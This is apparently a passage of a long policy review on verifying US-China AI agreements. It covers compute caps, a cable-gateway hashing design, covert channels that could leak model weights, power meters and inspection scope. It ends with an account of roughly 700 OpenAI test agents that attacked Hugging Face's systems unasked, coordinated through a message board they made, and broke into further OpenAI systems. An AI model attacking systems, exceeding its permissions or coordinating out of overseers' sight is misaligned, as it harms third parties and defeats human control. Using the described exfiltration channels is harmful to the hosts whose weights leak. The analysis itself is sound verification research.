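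Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement halves every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take 10^25, and the developer can safely close only about 100 Rubin chips to inspectors instead of 800. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller hidden sites, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

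Baker and colleagues accept that limits on computing probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

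## Can instruments replace a human look inside?

Inspectors may need logs, training code and model weights to check what a data centre's chips have been doing, but no developer wants a rival to see this material. An instrument could process it inside the building and send out only the answer. Lawfare describes such techniques as "a great improvement" on having people look at sensitive things, because the host can prove that it ran an agreed test on its data without showing the data. But inspectors would have to write the test in advance, and both sides would have to trust the machine that runs it, which is probably the harder requirement for rival states to meet.

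### Recording traffic without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, gives a detailed design for showing that a cluster, a group of connected AI chips, did no undeclared work. Hidden work is usually of little use to a developer until its results leave the cluster, so the design puts equipment on the outgoing cables rather than on the chips.

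The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Someone could still guess the contents and test the guess by hashing it, so hashes work best for protecting long, unpredictable files.

A hash can serve as a commitment, a record that ties someone to a piece of information without revealing it. If inspectors hold the hash of yesterday's traffic, the host can't substitute different traffic next month, because the hashes wouldn't match.

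The procedure runs as follows:

1. The host routes every cable between the cluster and the outside world through a gateway, and physical monitoring ensures that nothing bypasses it.
2. The gateway cleans the traffic. Network messages have spare fields in which a host could hide information, so the gateway overwrites them. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
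3. A processor that the inspectors trust calculates hashes of the messages' contents.
4. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The host calculates the hashes too and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
5. The host stores the original traffic.
6. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the host has to put the matching traffic into a secure checking facility.
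7. Computers there confirm that the traffic matches the hash, repeat the declared work, and test whether the rules allowed it. The inspectors receive only the verdict.

The gateway overwrites some of the spare fields with random numbers. Neither side may choose these numbers alone, because it could use them to send a message. So each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. If at least one side picked at random, the result is random.

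### How far a sample goes

The number of checks that inspectors need doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, whether the site produces a million records or a trillion.

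*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by Cankaya on the wider system, applies this to 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks in a day find no violations, inspectors can be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, though that could still be more than 4 million requests. Sampling therefore suits limits on large-scale work, where a tiny share of the requests can't achieve much, but it would almost never catch one person who asks a model once for help with a weapon.

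Some rules are also easier to test than others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, another version of Cankaya's draft, suggests that developers run only models on an approved list, even internally. A computer can test that by comparing hashes. Deciding whether a particular answer helped somebody make a virus takes judgement, and Cankaya would leave that to AI inspectors inside the facility, though they could make mistakes.

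False alarms could be a serious problem. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but if they excuse them all, a cheater can blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults before they rely on it, and to agree on how much more the host must disclose after each kind of mismatch.

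### Why the design relies on glass

The design's main attraction is that neither side needs to trust a processor supplied by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing the impurities in its silicon. Such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. According to Cankaya's draft, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

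An optical splitter has no electronics, so experts from both sides can examine it and agree on what it does. One supporter has proposed calling the whole system the "Glass Perimeter", because glass fibre forms the boundary between the two sides' equipment. The system includes the gateway, which records traffic, and the checking facility, which Cankaya would put inside the host's data centre.

Both sides bring their own computers to this facility. The host gives the inspectors' computer the traffic and the model weights, but that computer can send data out only through a splitter that the host monitors. The host's equipment also receives and retransmits each outgoing signal, in case the inspectors' device has hidden a code in the timing or colour of the light. A malicious computer could therefore hold a complete copy of the weights but have no way to send it out.

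The protection depends on somebody making sure that no unknown cable, radio transmitter or signal on the power line in the building bypasses the glass. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, along with random inspections of the equipment. If examining a splitter thoroughly means destroying it, the host should be able to swap in a spare immediately so that inspectors can take the original to a laboratory. The host may also want inspectors from different backgrounds, so that they watch each other.

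The Glass Perimeter replaces human inspection of code and weights, but it keeps people and foreign equipment permanently on site. Some hosts may find a locked box of a rival's electronics in their data centre harder to accept than an escorted visitor.

### Repeating the work exactly

The checking facility has to get the same result as the original run, which is hard because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds to the nearest whole number after every step. If it adds 0.4 to 10 three times, it gets 10 each time. If it first adds the three 0.4s together, it gets 1, and then 11. AI chips split enormous sums among thousands of small units, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run.

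If inspectors tolerate small differences, a host can use them to hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bit could get through with each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, someone could send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days, even with the gateway working as designed. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap. They propose closing it by requiring hosts to record the details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the chips handled together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives exactly repeatable results, supposedly with little loss of speed, so the gap may close soon.

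*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* approaches the same problem by having inspectors measure how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the cluster. If it predicts a token with certainty, that token can't carry a hidden message. If it gives the token a probability of 93 per cent, about 0.1 bit remains unexplained (−log₂ 0.93 ≈ 0.1). The host could repeat the computation in an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors could repeat it in one that the host controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it.

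Zero-knowledge proofs would make the guarded computers in the checking facility unnecessary, but they take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites about 800 chip-seconds for one proof about a model with 13 billion weights. That may be practical because sampling needs so few checks. In the earlier example, 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce the 11,000 proofs needed each day. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, although nobody has measured this.

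*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that the host can produce much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. The host commits to every intermediate number in a model's calculation, and the inspectors open a few of them along random paths from the answer back to the question. The opened numbers may include some of the model's weights, and the paper leaves hiding the weights to future work.

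Training is harder to repeat than a single answer, because a training run can last for months. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a small block of it, consisting of a few layers of the model over a few training steps:

- During training, the developer records hashes of the weights and of the numbers that pass in and out of each block.
- The checking computer loads one block and confirms that its contents match the hashes.
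- It repeats the calculations, including the adjustment of the weights, and compares the results within a set tolerance.
- It reports a pass or a fail.

Cankaya adds a precaution for when inspectors must use a powerful computer they don't fully trust. The inspectors give it the inputs but not the host's claimed result, so a sabotaged machine can't simply return the expected answer. A much simpler device, which the inspectors do trust, then compares the computer's output with the host's claim.

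### Work that never leaves the building

A host could train a secret model, use it inside the cluster to design a better model, for instance, and send out only a short conclusion. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway can't stop such very small leaks. Inspectors would need other evidence of how busy the chips were, such as readings from taps on the cables between them.

The gateway was also designed mainly for clusters that answer customers' requests. During training, chips exchange far more data with each other, so inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or build taps fast enough for its internal network.

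### Chips that report on themselves

On-chip attestation could be much more convenient. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and inspectors can verify the signature from anywhere. Some processors also have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The checks in *Trusting What You Cannot See* run inside such an environment.

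Current chips can attest to some of their software, but a treaty would need trustworthy reports of how much work each chip did and how fast. The tamper-resistant circuits and monitoring software for this don't exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). New AI chips also take years to develop, and even a good design wouldn't cover existing ones.

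The inspectors have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and everyone who supplied it, to have kept the key safe and added nothing else to the chip. Beijing would have to believe that an American chip designer could refuse a secret request from Washington, which in turn would have to believe that Chinese engineers couldn't extract the key from a chip in their own building. Attestation therefore suits an outside assessor and a company in the same country much better than two rival states.

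### What an electricity meter can show

An inspector's meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the chip or its software. Every operation takes energy, so the total ought to limit how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues tested how tight that limit is for one chip, starting from a simple sum:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use. Inspectors know how much work the host declared, but the energy it needs depends on conditions that the host controls and the meter can't detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the declared work and overhead could take anywhere from 80 to 100 units. If the meter reads 100, up to 20 units may have gone to something else.

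On an NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period, even if they knew which number format the declared work used. The figure can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in the declared format, and hidden work could use a less precise format that the chip runs faster. It is also deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the worst value of every unknown at once. But in tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the total energy still looked consistent with the declared work. The most work that could be hidden is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity, and even the lower figure is far too loose to enforce a limit on training.

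Inspectors could re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it takes. This would lower the upper figure to 0.34 if they also knew the clock speed at which the host's chip ran, but no method for checking that is ready. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. Under further assumptions about what kind of work the host might hide and how much power the chip uses when idle, it falls to 0.059.

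Even this best case leaves a lot of room. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, 5.9 per cent of the capacity over 90 days is

0.059 × 100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 operations

which is more than four times the example's limit of 10^25. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, and how their result carries over to a whole site is an open question. A meter could still expose a crude lie, such as a hall full of chips that the host calls idle but that draws nearly full power. For anything subtler, inspectors would have to combine it with other instruments.

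### How much do the checks leak?

A host will ask how much inspectors learn beyond the verdict. Conditional mutual information, a measure from information theory, is the number of bits by which a check reduces the inspectors' uncertainty about a secret once they know the verdict. Suppose a secret efficiency figure has 1,024 equally likely values, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the verdict reveals nothing about it. If seeing how long the check took lets the inspectors narrow the figure to 256 values, or 8 bits, the check has leaked 2 bits. The security firm zkSecurity lists a recent paper that applies this measure to the collateral leakage of AI verification.

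*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) sets a numerical limit on the leakage. An AI model inside a trusted execution environment reads the developer's code and answers the auditor's questions about it, such as whether it implements the algorithm described in a paper. The auditor gets signed answers but never sees the code. An auditor with unlimited questions could gradually reconstruct the code, so the system allows only a fixed number, which limits the leak to about 80 bits per session.

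A model that takes up two terabytes contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so stealing it 80 bits at a time would take 200 billion sessions. But 80 bits are enough to reveal a small secret, such as the number of layers in a model or whether the developer uses a particular training method. The host would therefore still want to veto some questions, because a bit limit protects ideas poorly even though it protects weights very well.

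In the Glass Perimeter, an honest host passes nearly every check, so inspectors learn almost nothing new from a long series of passes. However, the inspectors' equipment could be set up to report faults as a code, with each fault conveying one bit. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree on a normal fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

### What is ready, and what it costs

Most of this equipment is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, so the problem looks solvable, but nobody has yet shown the complete gateway working in hardware.

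Pilot projects have begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and recomputes their work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms have an interest in sounding hopeful because they work on such equipment, but publishing failures should make Lucid's results more credible.

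In Cankaya's draft, the target cost of the whole system is below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. For a site with $5 billion of hardware, 1 per cent is $50 million.

| Instrument | Maturity in 2026 | Cost | Who must trust what | Physical access still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway on the cables | Software simulation | A small team for a few months to develop a demonstration device | Each side trusts its own processors, and both trust the splitters | Equipment on every outgoing cable, and a monitored building |
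| Re-running samples | Pilot on one rack | Some spare chips, and storage for the traffic | Each side trusts its own computers | A guarded room, usually on the site |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on mid-sized models | About 800 chip-seconds per proof at 13 billion weights | Both trust the mathematics and the software | Taps that tie the proofs to real traffic |
| On-chip attestation | Partly available, but not for measuring workloads | Years of chip development | Inspectors trust the manufacturer and its suppliers | Checks for tampering |
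| Power meters | Laboratory tests on single chips | Meters that hosts can add to existing sites | Inspectors trust the meter, and need other proof that the declared work ran | The power supply |

The gateway resembles the portal at Votkinsk, where inspectors checked what came out of a missile factory without going in, and the checking facility resembles the information barrier that Britain and Norway built for warheads. But unlike a missile, which had to leave the factory to be used, a model can do useful work inside the data centre. Weights can also be copied and passed on, as Ansari points out, without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. The information barrier answered one fixed question with electronics simple enough for both sides to examine. The checking facility has to run large models and answer new questions on processors that neither side can fully examine,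 so its security depends on controlling every cable into and out of the room.

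## Should inspectors see the whole laboratory or only a narrow part?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, proposes sending inspectors rather than waiting for better instruments, and showing them nearly everything. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, which the commentary calls whole-lab inspection. Two weeks later, Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued for nearly the opposite in *Proving the Negative*. In Daley's view, inspectors should learn whether the host is complying and as little else as possible, and the host should be able to check that limit.

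### The case for seeing everything

Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors would walk around the offices and data halls and question employees. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of security.

AI Frontiers expects this to be easy to set up. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and automate tasks, and they keep logs of their experiments. A company would mainly need to give inspectors permission to read these records. Inspectors could have AI agents search them for possible violations, then investigate the suspicious cases themselves.

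The main attraction is that broad access could enforce rules that a chip count can't:

- limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, which inspectors would check by starting with the jobs that use the most chips
- a maximum time that AI agents may work without a person, and a ban on their starting training runs
- limits on post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches an existing model skills such as coding, with exceptions for safety and medicine

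The first two address automated AI research, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear most. Someone who reads the logs and talks to the researchers has a fair chance of noticing a forbidden project that needs only a few chips, which a power meter would miss.

Whole-lab inspection could also start soon, since it needs no inventions. AI Frontiers would use inspectors to buy time for developing better instruments.

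The commentary's historical argument is weaker. It cites the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. The hosts covered the warheads first, and the inspectors did not read the base commanders' correspondence, so the precedent supports admitting people on narrow terms.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley starts from a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance, but neither would have to stop training. A joint secretariat would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if they didn't match.

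Even these records could reveal a lot. A series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, the records could indicate when a new model is due. A rival can also store them and analyse them years later with better tools.

AI makes this worse, because the same analysis that finds a forbidden training run also finds secrets. Daley describes a loop:

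1. The host fears what a rival could infer from its data, so it hands over less.
2. With less data, the inspecting side is less sure that the host is complying.
3. The inspecting side turns to better analysis. This recovers some certainty, but it also becomes harder to say how many secrets the data will yield.
4. The host assumes the worst and becomes more reluctant to give access, while the inspecting side asks for more.
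5. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs point to the remaining doubt and demand stronger proof. That takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

Monitoring software that gets more evidence from each record can leave inspectors with less evidence overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a host will accept losing 60 points of secrets a month, and each record it hands over reveals 1 point of secrets and 1 point of evidence about compliance. The host hands over 60 records, and the inspectors get 60 points of evidence. New software then doubles the evidence in each record but triples the secrets. The host now hands over only 20 records, so the inspectors get 40 points of evidence.

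If a filter halved the secrets in each record, from 3 points to 1.5, the host could hand over 40 records and the inspectors would get 80 points. This is roughly what Daley means by filterability. The compliance answer must be separable from everything else, and the host must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore collateral information doesn't meet these requirements, and under whole-lab inspection the host would have little more than such a promise.

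Nobody has yet shown that filterability works against a hostile state. The research Daley cites measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks.

Filters also do little about the politics in the last step. In the test-ban debates, a known way to cheat was to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. The effect was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on whether anyone would notice the digging. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favored a cheat, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way to hide a training run. Daley therefore wants both sides to test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, work that took scientists two decades for the test ban.

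Inspectors who see the laboratory only through a filter will probably miss a danger that the negotiators didn't anticipate, a drawback that Daley partly concedes. A filter has to be designed around a fixed question, and some verification tools work for only one claim, as Amodo points out, so governments have to decide early which claims matter. But models can now gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

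### The case for admitting no rival

A third position is that no inspector from a rival state belongs in an AI company, however narrow the terms. The best argument for this is that a host can expel inspectors when an agreement breaks down, but they keep what they learned. Knowledge of a good training method stays useful long after a count of tanks would be out of date. Equal access is also a bad trade for the leading side, which would reveal more than it learned. It could rely on satellites, spies and export controls instead.

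Some American leaders reject the kind of agreement that would need inspectors. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a milder alternative. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now. Instead, each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange testing methods that help safety much more than capability. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

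Talks would also give each side some evidence about the other. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but they can often find out by asking a few detailed questions whether anyone in Beijing has thought about it. That seems right, and asking questions requires no access. However, the answers can't show whether a developer kept a promise, and Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient.

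### What Chinese writers have said about verification

Beijing's first public reactions to Amodei's pacing plan were hostile, and the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the plan also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei talked about China and only touched on slowing down. In the wider Chinese technology and policy world, they found scepticism about Amodei's motives and whether the plan could work. Some influential people told them privately that they were interested in pacing.

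Senior Chinese sources take the danger seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements chosen to show willingness to cooperate, quotes Xi calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the journal did not call for slowing down.

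The clearest Chinese statement on verification is Dong (2026), *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, since Cold War arms control did not wait for it. Dong also concedes to Washington that a safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be".

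Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests before a model is released, and wants systems to keep tamper-evident records afterwards of which model ran and what it did. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would work out how to do this "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". That condition rules out at least the part of whole-lab inspection where inspectors read the code and messages.

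The other condition is that both sides design the test together. Dong complains that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for keeping competitors out. A Chinese developer would therefore have reason to object even to a narrow test if Americans alone had written it.

Other scholars at Tsinghua are more cautious. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao writes that the sensitivity of nuclear and other strategic capabilities makes mutual transparency hard to achieve soon, and would begin with less sensitive subjects. Xiao Qian, writing separately, suggests emergency contacts between agencies and a technical working group that meets regularly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI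 Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also wants researchers to be able to meet without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputation. Any such risks would be greater for an inspector than for a researcher talking at a conference.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published together on 24 November, comes nearest to a shared position. It turns the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that can be checked. It discusses checking them through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats these three approaches as complementary. Because it starts from defined claims, it is closer to Daley than to AI Frontiers. Shih, Song and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, more testing and talks with authorities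 and companies.

None of these Chinese texts proposes giving a rival's inspectors general access to a laboratory.

### How much leaks already?

AI Frontiers argues that broad access would show inspectors little that their governments couldn't get anyway. Employees move between companies, publish their research and post breakthroughs on internal chat. States can also steal secrets by bribing or threatening insiders, breaking into networks, or hiding spyware in equipment before delivery.

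There is good evidence that code and documents are poorly protected. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, reached the company's internal code, and proved it by proposing a harmless change. A state's hackers would have more time and money, and no reason to disclose the breach.

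Insiders have also taken secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

The evidence about models is different. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood described how developers open fraudulent accounts, ask the model questions in bulk and train on the replies. All the major American AI companies have made similar accusations. Washington threatened sanctions in response, and China's commerce ministry accused it of double standards.

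If the accusations are true, they count somewhat against the claim that everything has leaked. A company that already had the weights would have little need to buy answers one at a time, though a spy agency might have weights that it doesn't share with companies. The small gap between Chinese and American models is also inconclusive. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close the Chinese model Kimi K3 came to American ones, but Chinese researchers may have got there mostly by themselves. Sheehan calls them "incredibly inventive" with far less computing power.

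So the argument holds up fairly well for code and documents, but there is little public evidence for it for weights. It also doesn't account for when a secret gets out. If a new training method usually reaches a rival after nine months, but an inspector would learn it after one, the developer loses eight months of its head start, even though the secret would have come out anyway.

The argument also gets weaker as security improves. Harjas wants American companies to stop developing more capable AI until they can keep out a foreign state's hackers. If they managed that, inspectors could become the largest remaining source of leaks.

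### Is seeing as useful as copying?

Read-only access protects a model's weights well, provided that the inspector can't connect a drive or send a file. An inspector who read one weight per second would need about 32,000 years to get through a model with a trillion of them.

Training methods are different because an engineer can remember one and describe it later. The pages that Ding took were valuable for the information in them, and an inspector with a good memory could take home some information of that kind without copying anything. The rival would still need chips and skilled engineers to use it. But a method that reduces the computing needed is most valuable to the side with fewer chips, which at present is China.

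Read-only access can also lead to copying, even if nobody breaks a rule. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to read through its data. If the inspectors' AI runs on their own servers, the data has to leave the building. If the company supplies the AI, the inspectors have to trust it to report violations by its owner. The two sides could run the search in a guarded room, like the checking facility in Cankaya's design, but whole-lab inspection would then need some of the technology it was meant to avoid.

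The United States and China already distrust each other's AI. According to Xiao, the Chinese company Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude. Alibaba seems unlikely to let Claude read all its messages on behalf of American inspectors. AI agents can also exceed their instructions. Dong cites a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents in controlled security tests.

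### Would broad access help an attacker?

Letting inspectors see the whole laboratory would probably expose more than its research. Internal messages show which employees are in debt or angry with their managers, which would help someone recruiting spies. Security logs show which intrusions the company notices. Daley points out that a cluster may also run work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and inspectors who can see every job on the cluster would see that work too.

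The fallback plan in AI Frontiers makes the problem worse. If either country refused inspection or later withdrew it, the other could cut off its chip supplies, corrupt its training data, or attack its chips with malware like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. An inspector who had spent six months reading a company's logs would know where its training data comes from and how to tamper with it, so the host would be giving access to the people best placed to sabotage it if the agreement failed. Coe and Vaynman expect even an honest state to refuse inspection in this situation.

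A host could reduce the danger by closing off security logs, personal messages and military work, and by letting inspectors read the rest only on supervised screens. AI Frontiers names no such exclusion zones. With them, whole-lab inspection would become a form of managed access, about the broadest that rival states could plausibly agree to, and inspectors might still find a banned research project. For verifying a limit on large training runs, narrow access is the better choice because it reveals much less.

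### Does the leader gain from reciprocity?

Daley's agreement assumes that both sides value warning of what the other is doing. That is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large lead brings a permanent advantage, warning the follower weakens that advantage, so the leader has little reason to take part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting win is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 0, and an agreement with inspections is worth 6. A leader that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 7 from racing, so it doesn't sign. A follower with a 30 per cent chance expects 3 and does. Now add a chance r that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with 0, and assume that the agreement prevents it. The leader is better off signing if

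10 × 0.7 × (1 − r) < 6

which is true once r exceeds about 14 per cent. If a disaster is worse than losing, a smaller risk is enough. An agreement that only gives warning, like Daley's, would prevent fewer disasters, so the leader would have to be more worried before it signed.

The leader's decision thus depends on how lasting it thinks a win would be and how dangerous it considers the race. American leaders mostly talk as if the lead were worth a great deal, and Trump cited it to explain why he was reluctant to add guardrails. A paper Anthropic published in May contrasts a future in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which China stays level and authoritarian states lead in AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the joint paper, attacked this view as unfounded confidence.

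Nobody can settle that dispute with present evidence, but the narrowing gap favours Ding's side. A lead of a few months is less likely to become permanent than one of several years, and a leader that expects a rival to catch up has more to gain from seeing inside that rival's laboratories.

The follower may not want inspectors either. Amodei has proposed that Washington crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. American inspectors with full access to a Chinese laboratory would learn where its chips came from and which foreign data centres it rents. A developer with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to refuse them entry, even if it had kept every promise about what it trained.

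## What has happened when outsiders were let into AI companies?

No government is publicly known to have inspected a rival's AI laboratory, even in part. But AI companies have let in outside assessors, and two competitors have tested each other's models. These cases show what companies keep closed even to visitors they have chosen.

The best-documented visit followed an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they coordinated for several days through a message board they had set up.

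### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, which does research on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- Time: the agreement of 29 July provided for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later invited the three back twice, for two days each time.
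- Period: OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July.
- Questions: the two sides agreed on seven, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did.
- Publication: the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their visit. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.
- Money: METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

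OpenAI put some periods, some subjects and one model off limits. The dates excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training, which went back to May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would help.

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing how the model would behave under slightly different conditions.

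METR had published its own list of what a full investigation needs the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which makes a useful yardstick:

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the three investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents |
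| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR had also written that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The visit was one of these, so it didn't violate METR's standard.

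### How the investigators checked for missing evidence

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI supplied it, so it's unclear how they could know they had everything relevant.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection can mislead even if the host is honest, because it shows the agents at their worst moments and leaves out whatever the search terms missed. The investigators noted these gaps in a draft. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple rule, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board in the relevant week.

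They tested this larger set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They judged that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. As in the random checks of chips, if the set had lacked the transcripts for 3 per cent of the messages, 100 picks would have had about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.

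The test compares two sets of records, both from OpenAI. It would catch a host that forgot some transcripts, but not one that had deleted the same agents' records from both sets. Such deletion is unlikely for this visit, since OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and seems to have wanted it understood. It would be the main concern in a treaty between rivals, and inspectors would want one set of records to come from equipment that the host doesn't control.

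Still, the second and third visits are the most encouraging part of this history. OpenAI gave its visitors more access when they explained what was missing, whereas the Soviet command in East Germany closed more land as observers tried to see more.

### Letting an OpenAI model read the evidence

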